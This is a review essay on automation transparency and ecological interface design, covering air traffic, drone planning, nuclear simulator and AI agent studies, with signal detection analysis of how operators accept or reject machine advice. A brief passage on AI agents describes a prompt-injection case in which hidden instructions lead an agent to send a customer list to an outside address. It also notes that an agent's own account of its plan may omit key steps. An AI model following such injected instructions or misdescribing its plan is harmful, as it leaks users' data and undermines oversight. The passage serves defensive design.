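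The reply is therefore strongest where there is plenty of space and one person manages the traffic throughout. In a busy sector, the designers have more reason to worry that controllers will disagree with sound advice. Letting controllers set their preferred separation in advance would be a better remedy than hiding the alternatives, because controllers need that information to see when an advisory is wrong. MAHALO's researchers consider preferred separation the most promising setting to make adjustable.

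### How training and experience change the response

People may also deliberate longer because an ecological display has taught them to think about traffic differently. In *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, Borst, Visser and colleagues (2019) taught 16 students five rules for solving conflicts, such as sending the slower of two crossing aircraft behind the faster one. Half of the students practised with the solution space diagram and half with an ordinary radar screen. The researchers removed the diagram on the second day of training, and both groups took the final test with ordinary radar. They excluded one outlier from each group, leaving seven students in each.

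Students who had trained with the diagram performed no better at the main task. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they recognised the type of conflict or chose the right aircraft and direction, and every student kept the aircraft more than 6 miles apart. But the students trained with the diagram compared possible solutions with wider goals, such as keeping aircraft close to their routes, in 11 of 35 cases, compared with 4 of 35 in the other group. Their aircraft also flew significantly fewer extra miles in four of the five types of conflict.

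These students tended to take longer, although the difference was not significant. They had no diagram to inspect during the test, so any delay must have come from how they thought about the traffic. The Delft participants may likewise have spent some of their time on advisories looking for a shorter route rather than checking whether the advice was safe. The researchers add that losing the diagram may also have confused the students and slowed them down.

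The training study also supports teaching people how to use a display. Borst and colleagues cite earlier work in which some students used an ecological display only as a set of quick cues and gained little understanding from it. In air traffic control, such a student might learn to drag an aircraft's arrow into the nearest white space without asking why it is white. People could also use the explicit links superficially, since they can hover over aircraft for a long time without comparing the zones with the radar picture.

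Ecological displays can also make people faster. In *Exploring Effects of Ecological Visual Analytics Interfaces on Experts' and Novices' Decision-Making*, Zohrevandi, Westin and colleagues (2022) gave 45 students with no experience of air traffic control one of two new displays. Both displays showed conflicts by time and altitude and marked the manoeuvres that would solve them. The students also used a simplified version of current equipment. Their median time to answer ten questions about the traffic fell from 457 to 289 seconds with one display, and from 498 to 265 with the other. With the new displays, they also made fewer errors and resolved all the conflicts sooner.

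The researchers left out seven students, mostly because they were slow, so the results describe people who coped reasonably well. The comparison also favoured the new displays. With the ordinary equipment, students had to calculate a solution or try out manoeuvres until one worked. At Delft, both groups already had a diagram of the safe manoeuvres, so the links could not save that kind of effort. The 45 students also had no automated advice to judge. Their results show that ecological displays do not slow people down in general, but give little evidence about how long it takes to check a machine's recommendation.

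The students also started acting sooner with the new displays, although they had not lost any authority to automation. The early actions of participants at Delft are therefore weak evidence that they resented the automation.

Professional experience might still affect whether operators check advice or take over. When Zohrevandi and colleagues compared the students with controllers from an earlier study, they concluded that the benefits came more from the displays than from expertise. But that comparison concerned solving conflicts. In the 2015 study of advice, the experienced controllers accepted 95 per cent of the advice and the trainees 72 per cent. The two groups took part in different experiments, and the experienced group had only five people, so the gap may have little to do with experience.

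### A comparison that would separate the explanations

A new experiment could independently vary the links and the rules for taking control. Half of the participants would have explicit links. Everyone would complete some runs in which they had to answer an advisory to gain control of an aircraft, as at Delft, and others in which they could steer any aircraft at any time. Every run would include both correct and incorrect conflict advice, and some of the correct advice would repeat the participant's own earlier solution.

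The researchers would also teach half of the link group to click on the zones beside an advisory. They would record when participants were checking the advice and when they were steering something else. The explanations then lead to different results:

- If the rules caused the takeovers, participants would stop clicking "accept" just to gain control once they could steer freely.
- If checking causes the delay, people with links would spend longer examining advisories, and would catch more errors when they did.
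- If the problem is an inefficient search, people who had learned to click on zones would answer faster than other link users.
- If personal style matters most, participants would accept their own solutions and override equally safe alternatives.
- If people resist the machine's authority, they would reject their own solutions more often when the researchers attributed them to a computer than when they attributed them to a colleague.

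The experiment would need more people than the original. With 26 in each group, it would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations in average response time, roughly half the smallest difference that groups of eight could reliably detect.

The most informative test would give participants correct advice that reproduces their own solutions, when they can already steer every aircraft. They would not need to click a button to take control, and would have no obvious clash of style to object to. If participants with explicit links still rejected this advice more often than those without them, the links themselves would be the cause.

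## Showing the goals of the work or the goals of the automation

The solution space diagram shows which headings and speeds keep aircraft apart, whether a person or a program selects them. It does not show why a program selected one safe heading over another. Some designers accept this because an operator with a good picture of the work can judge any advice against it. Others would add the automation's goals and methods to the display, since people who don't know them can easily misread what the automation does.

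The view that displays should show the goals of the work follows from Vicente and Rasmussen's decision to leave every controlling agent out of the abstraction hierarchy. Flach, Vicente and colleagues (1998) defend a related position in *An Ecological Approach to Interface Design*. They compare designs centred on technology, the user, control and use, and argue that the use-centred (ecological) approach gives the widest framework, supported by the other three. A description of the work also stays valid when a company replaces its software.

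The Boeing 737 MAX best illustrates the second view. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) examines the aircraft for lessons about nuclear plants. Its larger engines sat further forward and higher than those of earlier models, which made it easier to pitch the nose up too steeply. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. In two fatal accidents, a wrong sensor reading caused MCAS to push the nose towards the ground. The pilots could tell that the nose was dropping, but nothing in the cockpit showed them that MCAS was responsible or what it was supposed to prevent. The flight crew manual did not mention MCAS.

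Skraaning and colleagues accept that some automation can stay hidden from operators. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year, and they see little technical reason to show drivers how it works. They also expect that displaying all the automation in a cockpit or control room would overload the people working there.

### Advice that meets the machine's goal and not the operator's

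Suppose a naval commander asks an automated planner to send a drone to photograph a harbour. The planner's developers also programmed it to minimise fuel use. The commander wants the flight to stay secret, but did not enter this as a goal because it seemed obvious.

| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour photographed | Yes | Yes |
| Fuel used | 30 litres | 40 litres |
| Time within range of enemy sensors | 6 minutes | None |

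The planner recommends the direct route. Its data and calculations are correct, but the advice would give the mission away.

A map of the work that marks the range of the enemy's sensors would reveal the problem at a glance, because the recommended route crosses that range. A display of the machine's goals would list the photograph and the fuel. The commander could easily miss that secrecy was not on the list, and the list alone would not show whether the omission matters on this route.

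The list of goals becomes more useful once the commander has seen the problem, because they can then see that they need to add secrecy to the instructions. Without the list, they might reject the route, ask for another and receive a second shortcut through the sensors.

Neither kind of list would have helped at Delft, because the program and the controllers had the same goal of keeping the aircraft apart. The advice was wrong only because one aircraft had broadcast the wrong position.

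### How human and machine come to monitor different errors

Linegang, Stoner and colleagues (2006), in *Human-Automation Collaboration in Dynamic Mission Planning*, explain why such conflicts arise. They were designing displays for a US Navy programme on unmanned vehicles, in which experienced operators sometimes questioned the automated plans and had difficulty understanding how the software had produced them. In their model, the human gives the planner goals, the planner turns them into actions, and both then watch for "error", meaning a gap between the goals and events that calls for a new plan. The gap depends on which goals each of them is using:

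- *Explicit goals* are those the human has entered, such as photographing the harbour. Both monitor these.
- *Implicit goals* are those the human has in mind but has not entered, such as secrecy.
- *Pre-programmed goals* are those the developers built into the software, such as saving fuel.

Let x, i and p be the shortfalls on the explicit, implicit and pre-programmed goals, measured on a common scale. The human monitors x + i and the machine monitors x + p. The explicit part cancels, so the two assessments differ by i − p. Better monitoring of the explicit goals does not reduce this difference.

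On the direct route, the planner calculates no error, but the commander sees six minutes of exposure. Sending the drone on the detour satisfies the commander, but the planner then registers 10 litres of wasted fuel and may steer the drone back towards the sensors the next time it calculates a plan. Linegang and colleagues expect the mismatch to grow in this way as the machine and the human act on different sets of goals.

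They also argue that asking experts what they want to see can make matters worse, because experts ask for information about their own goals. The screen then gives even less prominence to the machine's pre-programmed goals, which experts already think about least.

Their alternative starts from an abstraction hierarchy for surveillance missions, with three purposes at the top: gathering intelligence, preserving the vehicles and maintaining secrecy. On the proposed map, a blue boundary marks where the enemy could detect a vehicle and a red one marks where the vehicle could be lost. The operator can break the red boundary down into enemy weapons, bad weather and the limits of the vehicle's range. The map would also expose the opposite mistake. Late in a mission, a commander may no longer care much about secrecy, but a planner that treats both boundaries alike still sends vehicles on long detours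 around the blue one.

Linegang and colleagues expect a display of the whole hierarchy to make operators aware of the goals that influence the automation. This should work for fuel, which is a real constraint on the mission. It would not work for a goal that exists only in the software, such as a preference for routes that take less time to compute, because an analysis of surveillance work would never reveal it.

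The hierarchy also leaves out how the planner weighs one goal against another. Suppose the commander adds secrecy to the instructions, and the software counts each minute of exposure as one litre of fuel. The direct route then totals the equivalent of 36 litres and the detour 40, so the planner still recommends the direct route. It would switch to the detour only if a minute counted for more than about 1.7 litres. The map would show the commander that the advice was still wrong, but only a display of the planner's weights would show why adding the goal had not helped.

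The evidence for the design is thin. Linegang and colleagues showed their concepts to several groups of experts, who contradicted one another. Those familiar with the automated planners were generally positive, though they found problems in the interface. Others also objected to the underlying ideas, such as grouping categories of information that operators traditionally keep separate. The researchers intended to withhold judgement on criticism of features linked to pre-programmed goals, because their model predicts that experts will dislike those features. This is understandable, but it makes the design hard to refute, since even disapproval fits the model's prediction. The researchers did not run an experiment or measure whether anyone detected a bad plan.

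### Putting both on one screen

*Increasing the Transparency of Unmanned Systems* (Kilgore and Voshell, 2014) describes prototypes that combine both kinds of information. Suppose a planner assigns a target to a vehicle 30 miles away that travels at 240 knots, when another vehicle is 15 miles away but travels at 60. The assignment looks like a mistake on an ordinary map, even though the distant vehicle will arrive in seven and a half minutes and the nearer one in 15. In one prototype, the size of each vehicle's symbol shows how soon it can reach the target, and its opacity shows how well its sensors suit the task. The operator can compare all the vehicles at once instead of opening their specifications one by one.

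That still shows the work, because speed and sensors would matter no matter who assigned the target. Another prototype shows what the automation will do. A vehicle that loses its radio link may stay on its planned course, hold its heading indefinitely or fly to an emergency landing site, depending on its instructions. A typical display marks only where and when the link failed. Kilgore and Voshell's prototype also shows the path the vehicle should now be following, its estimated progress and where it will turn if contact returns. An operator could not work this out from the terrain, weather and traffic, because it depends on the vehicle's programming. The prototypes drew on expert feedback, which helps with usability but does not establish that operators would catch more errors.

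### Furukawa's displays of intentions and functions

Furukawa tested the effect of adding the automation's intentions to an ecological display. In a simulated process plant, automatic controllers and a human operator divided the work. One set of graphics followed standard ecological design. The other set also showed the controllers' goals, the means they were using and how these contributed to the system's top goal. Operators performed significantly better with the added information.

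Both displays were ecological, so the general benefits of ecological design cannot explain the difference in results. The extra information might have helped simply because there was more of it, but the result supports showing intentions in at least some partly automated work.

The reported gain, though, is in overall performance, not error detection. An operator who knows that a controller is about to add water to a tank can avoid opening another valve at the same moment. This improves performance even if the controller never makes a mistake. Furukawa argues that the display helps people predict the controllers' actions and plan in unfamiliar situations. That ought to make a strange action stand out, but better coordination could also explain the performance gain.

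Furukawa and Parasuraman studied the subject in other settings in *Supporting System-Centered View of Operators Through Ecological Interface Design* (2003), which covers two experiments in different domains, one of them flight simulation. They described the existing evidence that ecological design improves work with automation as limited. They argue that people can act effectively in unexpected situations if the display shows them the whole system. Acting effectively is a broader outcome than noticing that a machine's advice is wrong.

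Furukawa (2007), in *An Ecological Interface Design Approach to Human Supervision of a Robot Team*, describes a third setting in more detail. Twenty-two people played a computer game in which they directed robots to capture an opposing team's flag and bring it home. They could steer each robot by hand or use one of two automatic modes. One sent the robot straight to the flag and back, and the other kept it on guard until an opponent came within range.

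Eleven people used the original display, and the other eleven used it with two additional graphics. The first showed a robot's course to the flag and the strip on either side from which opponents could intercept it. The second showed the sector that each guarding robot could defend well, so that gaps in the defence were visible. Everyone practised until they had settled on a strategy, then played five games.

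People with the extra graphics captured an average of 1.20 flags per game, compared with 0.75 for the others (F(1, 20) = 6.164, p < 0.05). The groups did not differ significantly on the seven other measures, which included the percentage of games won and the number of flags the opponents captured. If the graphics had no effect and the eight measures were independent, at least one would still show a significant difference about a third of the time.

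The players' notes make the result somewhat more credible. Four of the five who mainly used the automatic attack consulted the strip along the robot's course, and eight of the ten who posted guards used the sectors to decide how far apart to place them. The six who attacked by hand had planned their routes in advance and no longer needed the strip during the games, although they said it had helped them develop their strategies during practice.

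Furukawa designed these graphics to show functions of the work, but the first also shows the robot's plan, since the strip follows the course the robot is about to take. Players can compare this course with the circumstances that could make it fail. A supervisor needs to make this comparison to reject a bad plan, but the study recorded how well people played, not whether they noticed when an automatic course was poor.

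### Three experiments in a nuclear simulator

Professional operators have also tested displays of automation in simulators that reproduce a whole nuclear plant. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on making the automation visible to licensed crews. The crews who tested ecological displays at Halden, by contrast, were dealing with disturbances in the plant itself.

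The first two experiments concerned automation that works on individual parts of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe the devices this automation uses. Interlocks block actions that would be dangerous at that moment, and controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure. Limitations and protections keep values within operating and safety limits, and automatic programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed order. The results of both experiments appeared to confirm that transparency improved human performance.

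In the third, the automation carried out the operating procedures and took control of the plant, while dedicated displays showed what the automation was doing. The benefit did not recur, and Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the principle to this kind of automation.

An earlier publication suggests that display details mattered even for simpler automation. *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs* (Britt, Skjerve and colleagues, 2002) reports two experiments in which licensed operators at Halden faced malfunctions of the automation. One interface used graphics and words to show explicitly what the automation was doing, while the other left operators to infer it. The first experiment found no clear effect on how well the operators and the automation performed together, but it pointed to specific changes in the interface. The second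 found a clear effect favouring one design, and the researchers used the results to recommend how to design explicit feedback.

These may be the same two experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson later reported, so they should not count as independent support. They bear more directly on faulty automation than Furukawa's studies do, because the automation did malfunction. But joint performance depends on both noticing a malfunction and responding to it, and a display could improve either one.

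### Why the benefit may not have recurred

The third experiment appears to be one from 2009 that Jamieson and Skraaning describe in more detail. The automation brought the plant from a cold start to 50 per cent of reactor power and did basic monitoring. Operators helped when something failed.

The displays may have been too demanding for the operators. Skraaning and colleagues cite the 2009 experiment as a demonstration that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks. A note beside a valve saying that an interlock is holding it shut takes almost no effort to read, whereas a separate screen about an agent takes attention away from the screens about the plant. Burns's finding that people diagnosed faults best when linked items were close together is consistent with this explanation. However, the lack of a benefit does not by itself show overload, because a display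 that operators ignored would also produce no benefit.

The operators were also unfamiliar with automation that actively controlled a whole plant, so they had to learn how it behaved as well as how to read its displays. If this unfamiliarity was the main obstacle, the benefit should return with practice. An experimenter could check by testing the same crews again after several weeks.

Crews may also have had little to gain from transparency because they were already keeping track of events. Researchers usually expect people who hand over control to lose track of events and perform badly when they have to step in. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for such episodes using measures of awareness and performance, video, simulator logs and interviews. They identified 17 probable cases, but after further analysis concluded that the expected decline in performance was absent.

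Besides transparency, the experiment varied the staffing of several reactor units, the overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios. A balanced design would keep these factors from favouring one display, but they could still make a modest benefit of transparency harder to detect. Transparency might also have helped in some combinations of conditions and hindered in others.

The kind of information on the displays is another possible explanation. An interlock holds a valve shut because opening it would be unsafe, so the goal of the automation is almost the same as a constraint of the work, and a display that shows one also shows the other. The display for an agent that carries out procedures, however, could report that the agent has reached step 12 and is about to start a pump without showing whether the plant is in a fit state for that step. An operator would then have to find the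 relevant readings elsewhere.

Of these explanations, unfamiliarity and the lack of a performance problem have the most direct support, because the researchers report both in the 2009 experiment. But the type of automation, the form of the display and the operators' task all changed between the first two experiments and the third, so the results cannot show which change mattered. The results support making simple devices visible more strongly than adding a screen about an agent.

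### Proposals for AI agents

Some researchers now want to apply ecological design to AI agents, programs that use a language model to break a request into smaller tasks and carry them out with software tools. Simões-Marques (2026), in *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, proposes replacing the usual "processing" bar with a live map of the agent's goals. The map has four levels, shown here for an agent that someone has asked to cut a company's data storage bill:

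| Level | What the map would show | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | The person's overall intention | Reduce the storage bill |
| Abstract function | The agent's plan and the causes it assumes | Nobody needs files unopened for a year, so removing them will save money |
| Generalized function | Its tools and actions | Search for old files, then delete them |
| Physical form | Data flows and code | The commands and the files they affect |

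The names of the levels come from ecological interface design, but here they describe the agent's plan instead of the work. All four levels can be consistent even if a contract requires the company to keep some of those files for seven years. A reviewer who knows about the contract could spot the false assumption at the second level, but other reviewers would need a display of the work with the protected files marked.

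The map would be more useful against another problem that Simões-Marques discusses, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page and the agent treats them as part of its task. If the storage agent acquired the sub-goal of sending a customer list to an outside address, that sub-goal would look out of place on the map. A display of the company's files might look normal until the agent had sent the list.

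Both uses depend on the map being accurate. The developers of a route planner can display the formula it minimises. A language model has no such formula for the goals of a particular task, so the software may have to prompt the model to describe its plan. Skraaning and colleagues draw a similar distinction between systems that people can interpret directly and opaque ones that need an explanation afterwards. An agent's description could leave out the step that matters. If the software kept a record of the commands the agent ran, independently of the model, that record would provide a separate check on the description, much as radar did for the broadcast positions at Delft.

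Simões-Marques combines the map with other ideas from recent work. The agent would present its sub-goals for approval before acting on them (Panchal, 2025). The display would also show how certain the agent is and which alternatives it did not pursue (Shen and colleagues, 2025). The agent should ask for clarification when it is unsure what the user wants (Kamalov and colleagues, 2026). Approval gives people a chance to stop a mistake, but it takes time. If an agent has 40 sub-goals and each takes 30 seconds to check, the full review takes 20 minutes, and the reviewer may start approving sub-goals without looking.

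The interface for AI agents is a proposal, and the relevant experiments used other kinds of automation. Furukawa's results suggest that displaying goals can help people work with automatic controllers, but the third nuclear experiment suggests that this benefit may not extend to an agent that runs a whole procedure. A direct test would give people an agent's plans with planted errors, some based on a misunderstood goal and others on a false fact about the work. The goal map should mainly help people detect the misunderstood goals, and a display of the work should mainly help them detect the false facts.

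## Whether visible reasoning sharpens judgement or only changes how often people agree

Experimenters who plant errors in a machine's advice often count how many of those errors people catch. The count can mislead because someone who rejects all the advice will catch every error. A display that makes people more suspicious raises the count without helping them tell wrong advice from right, and a reassuring display can lower it even if people understand the advice better. To tell a change in judgement from a change in how often people agree, experimenters also have to record whether people accepted the right advice.

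### Sensitivity and bias

*Sensitivity* is how well a person tells wrong advice from right, and *bias* is their general tendency to accept or reject advice. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, estimates both from H, the share of wrong advice that the person rejects, and F, the share of right advice that they reject.

The theory assumes that every advisory raises some amount of doubt. For right advisories the doubt follows a bell curve, and for wrong ones it follows a curve of the same width, centred on a higher level of doubt. The person rejects an advisory when the doubt passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

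d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Bias, written c, depends on where the threshold lies:

c = ½[z(H) + z(F)]

At c = 0 the threshold is halfway between the two centres. A negative value means that the person leans towards accepting.

Suppose an operator judges 1,000 advisories on each of three screens, and 200 of each thousand are wrong.

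| | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain screen | 60% (120 of 200) | 20% (160 of 800) | 1.1 | −0.29 |
| Reassuring screen | 45% (90 of 200) | 11% (88 of 800) | 1.1 | −0.68 |
| Informative screen | 75% (150 of 200) | 20% (160 of 800) | 1.5 | −0.08 |

With the reassuring screen, the operator is just as good at telling wrong advice from right as with the plain one, but catches 30 fewer errors and makes 72 fewer needless rejections. The plain screen is therefore better than the reassuring one only if a missed error does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a needless rejection. The informative screen is better than the plain one whatever that ratio is, because the operator catches 30 more errors without making any additional needless rejections.

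The share of correct answers doesn't show whether a screen improves judgement either. The operator catches the fewest errors with the reassuring screen but is right most often with it, 80 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent with the informative screen and 76 per cent with the plain one. An operator who accepted all the advice would also be right 80 per cent of the time.

Pooling the counts in the Delft thesis gives a d′ of about 0.3 with implicit links and 0.8 with explicit links. Both figures are rough because the correct advice included easy exit clearances.

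### Showing how a recommendation was calculated

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, measured sensitivity and bias in a larger experiment. They asked 131 undergraduates to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on each of 200 missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover the vehicle. Each mission weighted these criteria differently, and conditions along the route, such as rain, could raise or lower a vehicle's scores. A program called the Recommender proposed one vehicle, and participants had 25 seconds to accept it or choose the other.

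The Recommender was wrong on a quarter of the missions because it left out a relevant condition or miscalculated its effect. Participants could always see the vehicles' original scores, the weights and the conditions, so they could work out the answer themselves.

For half of the missions, the screen showed little of the Recommender's reasoning beyond the importance it gave each criterion. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each criterion, with bar charts of the calculated scores. A symbol above a bar marked each condition the Recommender had taken into account, next to the amount added to or subtracted from the score. If the Recommender had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing.

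Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft found the following among the 64 participants who received no information about the program's confidence:

| | Little reasoning shown | Full reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| d′ | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| c | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

The full display significantly improved participants' sensitivity and sped up their correct decisions, and they rated their workload lower. However, they caught almost no additional errors, and the whole gain in sensitivity came from accepting correct advice more often.

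Participants could tell wrong advice from right more accurately (sensitivity), but they also needed more doubt before they would reject advice (bias). The group averages imply that if participants had kept rejecting 15 per cent of the right advice, they would have caught about 82 per cent of the errors instead of 73 with the full display.

The display's form may have contributed to this. A green border marked the vehicle that the Recommender rated better on each criterion, so participants could see at a glance that the calculation supported the advice. An overlooked condition appeared only as a missing symbol, which people had to compare the chart with the map to notice.

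Finding a mistake in the calculation also didn't prove that the advice was wrong. On a tenth of the missions with right advice, the Recommender made a mistake too small to change its choice. Suppose the better vehicle is the one that uses less fuel, and the chart shows 40 litres for the recommended vehicle and 55 for the other. If the program left out a headwind that makes the recommended vehicle use 10 more litres, the advice is still right, but if the headwind adds 20 litres, it is wrong. A participant who notices the missing headwind has to redo the sum before deciding.

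In 20 practice missions without advice, the same participants had chosen the right vehicle 84 per cent of the time. With the Recommender, they were right about 82 per cent of the time when the screen showed little reasoning and 86 or 87 per cent when it showed more. They were still learning during practice, so this comparison probably overstates how much the Recommender helped. Even so, advice that was right three times in four seems to have helped them little unless they could see how the program had reached it.

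Like a means-ends display, the charts connect a fact about the route to a criterion that matters for the mission, and so to the recommendation. But the charts trace the program's calculation, whereas an abstraction hierarchy describes the work itself. The full display also contained more information, so the results don't show how much the connections contributed.

### Confidence labels

The other 67 participants also saw a label on each recommendation that described the program as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them that these meant 90 and 60 per cent, and the labels were accurate. Overall, participants with labels were no better or faster than those without them.

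The labels still affected individual decisions. When the label changed from "somewhat" to "highly" confident, participants accepted more of the right advice (91 per cent instead of 87) but rejected less of the wrong advice (64 per cent instead of 74). They also decided faster, in 10.3 seconds instead of 12.0. Their c moved from −0.23 to −0.53 while sensitivity did not change significantly, so the stronger label made them agree more often without helping them tell right advice from wrong.

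This is a reasonable way to use an accurate label. Anyone who accepted all the "highly confident" advice would have been right on 90 per cent of those missions, while the participants were right on about 88 per cent. Accepting all of it is a poor policy only if missing an error is much worse than rejecting good advice.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft thought a "somewhat confident" label might prompt people to examine the charts more closely, so that labels and charts together would help more than either alone. They found no sign of this. They contrast their result with a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which confidence information made pilots less likely to follow wrong advice about ice on the aircraft. There, low-confidence advice was right only 25 per cent of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it. Some reported doing so, even though this meant rejecting correct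 advice too.

A confidence label contains no goals, facts or links, so these results provide little evidence about means-ends displays. They show only that an interface can change how often people accept advice without changing their judgement.

### Letting operators choose when to see the reasoning

People might study the charts more carefully if they had asked to see them. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with the same kind of vehicle task, one with 73 students and one with 88. The Recommender was right 80 per cent of the time. In some missions the screen showed a fixed amount of reasoning, and in others participants could choose to see more.

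Participants asked for the fuller display on only 39 per cent of missions in one experiment and 43 per cent in the other, although it added no waiting time. About a fifth of them never asked for it. In the experiment with 73 students, those who varied their choice asked for it on missions they had rated as harder (an average of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the other missions). Higher stakes made no significant difference. Being able to choose did not improve sensitivity in either experiment.

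Leaving the choice to the operator is a problem when a mission looks easy because the program has overlooked something. The operator then sees no reason to open the charts that would reveal the mistake. The explicit links at Delft depended on a similar choice, since the screen highlighted nothing until someone pointed or clicked.

The fixed displays also produced a weaker result than before. In the experiment with 73 students, the fuller display raised acceptance of correct advice from 88 to 92 per cent and moved c from −0.30 to −0.48, but it did not significantly improve sensitivity. On this evidence alone, the display mostly made people agree more. The researchers had mixed the two displays across missions, which may have kept participants from developing a consistent way to read the charts. In the other experiment, which kept the displays in separate blocks, decisions were faster with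 the fuller display and the sensitivity results were closer to those of earlier studies.

Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their group's experiments to resolve the inconsistency. On average, the fuller display improved sensitivity, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and raised trust. It also increased the bias towards agreeing with the advice, and did not significantly raise the share of wrong advice that people rejected.

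This is solid evidence about one kind of display, but the six experiments used very similar tasks and came from the same research group. Other displays can have different effects. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) in which showing people fuller reasoning lowered both their sensitivity and the share of wrong advice they rejected.

The wider literature is also unlikely to show which part of a display helps. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, covers displays of an automated agent's goals, reasoning, expected outcomes and uncertainty. Every experiment in the review compared displays with less and more information, adding each new kind of information to what was already shown.

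### Explaining the rules beforehand

A designer can also explain the automation before the work starts. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) did this with 72 psychology students who had to steer a simulated ship clear of another. An aid recommended turning left or right and was correct on 28 of the 32 occasions when the ship had to turn.

The students learned from the instructions that the aid based its advice on three factors: how far apart the ships would pass, how far the turn would take the ship off its course, and the rules for avoiding collisions at sea, which favour turning right to pass behind the other ship. The aid gave each possible turn a penalty of up to one point for each factor and recommended the turn with the lower total. The students did not know the scoring.

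Pharmer and colleagues report that students followed the advice more often than people in an earlier study, who followed it 71 per cent of the time, and that they steered more safely as a result. But both the instructions and the aid had changed. The earlier aid ignored the collision rules, and people followed 89 per cent of its advice to turn right but only 63 per cent of its advice to turn left. Once the aid took those rules into account, its advice was probably closer to what people already wanted to do. The students may have accepted more of it for that reason, much as controllers in other experiments accepted advice that matched their own style.

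Greater compliance can also improve results without improving judgement. Suppose an aid is right 87.5 per cent of the time, and someone accepts 71 per cent of its advice at random and otherwise turns the opposite way. They will choose the correct turn about 66 per cent of the time. If they accept 85 per cent of the advice, still at random, they will be correct about 76 per cent of the time, although their d′ is zero in both cases.

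The instructions gave a verbal rationale by naming the aid's goals. They could help a student understand why the aid might recommend a left turn, but they didn't connect those goals to the two ships on the screen, so they did little to help students find the four wrong recommendations. In a second experiment, Pharmer and colleagues displayed confidence estimates beside the advice and, like Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, found no benefit.

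### Reliability and rare failures

The Recommender was wrong on a fifth or a quarter of its missions, so participants had good reason to look for errors. Operators in a real control room might see one wrong advisory in 100, or one in 10,000. The rarer errors are, the more doubtful an operator should be about a piece of advice before rejecting it.

Signal detection theory gives the best threshold. Measured in standard deviations from the centre of the curve for right advice, it is

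t = d′/2 + ln(R/C)/d′

where R is the number of right advisories for each wrong one, and C is the cost of missing an error divided by the cost of a needless rejection. The table shows the results for an operator with a d′ of 1.5.

| Wrong advisories | Cost of a missed error | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | Same as a needless rejection | 43% | 5% |
| 1 in 100 | Same as a needless rejection | 1% | Less than 0.01% |
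| 1 in 100 | 100 times a needless rejection | 78% | 23% |

The operator is equally sensitive in every row. If errors are rare, an operator who only wants to be right as often as possible should accept almost everything. If missing an error is 100 times as bad as rejecting a correct advisory, the operator should catch about eight of the ten errors in 1,000 advisories, but will also reject about 226 correct ones. With a display that doubled d′ to 3, the operator could catch nine of the ten and reject only about 67 correct ones. In safety-critical work, a better display may therefore be valuable largely because it lets operators be cautious without rejecting as much correct advice.

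People seem to examine reasoning more closely when they expect errors. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants in a vehicle task, before each block of missions, how reliable the advice would be. According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, the fuller display helped people reject more of the wrong advice in the low-reliability blocks but not in the high-reliability ones. Visible reasoning may therefore not help people catch errors in a good automated system, where errors are rare.

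A failure that comes without warning is harder still. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree, which falls harder the taller it stands. When a machine takes over more of a task, it helps more while it works, but people cope worse when it first fails.

He describes two experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati with a total of 48 participants, all of whom had some experience of air traffic control. An aid recommended ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft. It gave perfect advice for several blocks, then recommended a manoeuvre that would create a new conflict with another aircraft. The ordinary radar screen shows traffic only from above, but half of the participants also had a vertical display, a side view that showed the aircraft's altitudes.

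When the aid first failed, participants resolved fewer conflicts, but the drop was much smaller for those with the vertical display. Participants with the display also knew more about the traffic when questioned, and did slightly better when the advice was right. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) had reported that the aid and the vertical display helped both novices and professional controllers, even when the aid was imperfect.

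The vertical display showed raw traffic data and nothing about how the aid reached its advice, so the result supports the case for displaying the work instead of the automation's reasoning. The study doesn't test means-ends links, because the display added altitude information that the other participants could not see in the same form. The main measure, the share of conflicts that people resolved, also combines noticing bad advice with finding a better manoeuvre.

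Extra information can do harm if it fails too. In another simulation of air traffic control, 192 participants worked with one or both of two kinds of automation, which failed only once. One kind highlighted pairs of aircraft that might conflict, and the other resolved conflicts by itself. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, a related experiment, describes such aids. The highlighting marked every pair at the same altitude on converging paths, including pairs that would pass safely, so people still had to judge which conflicts were real. The resolving aid told one of the aircraft to climb 1,000 feet.

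| Automation provided | What failed | Share of people who missed the failure, compared with the top row |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving only | Resolving | – |
| Both | Resolving only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 percentage points higher |
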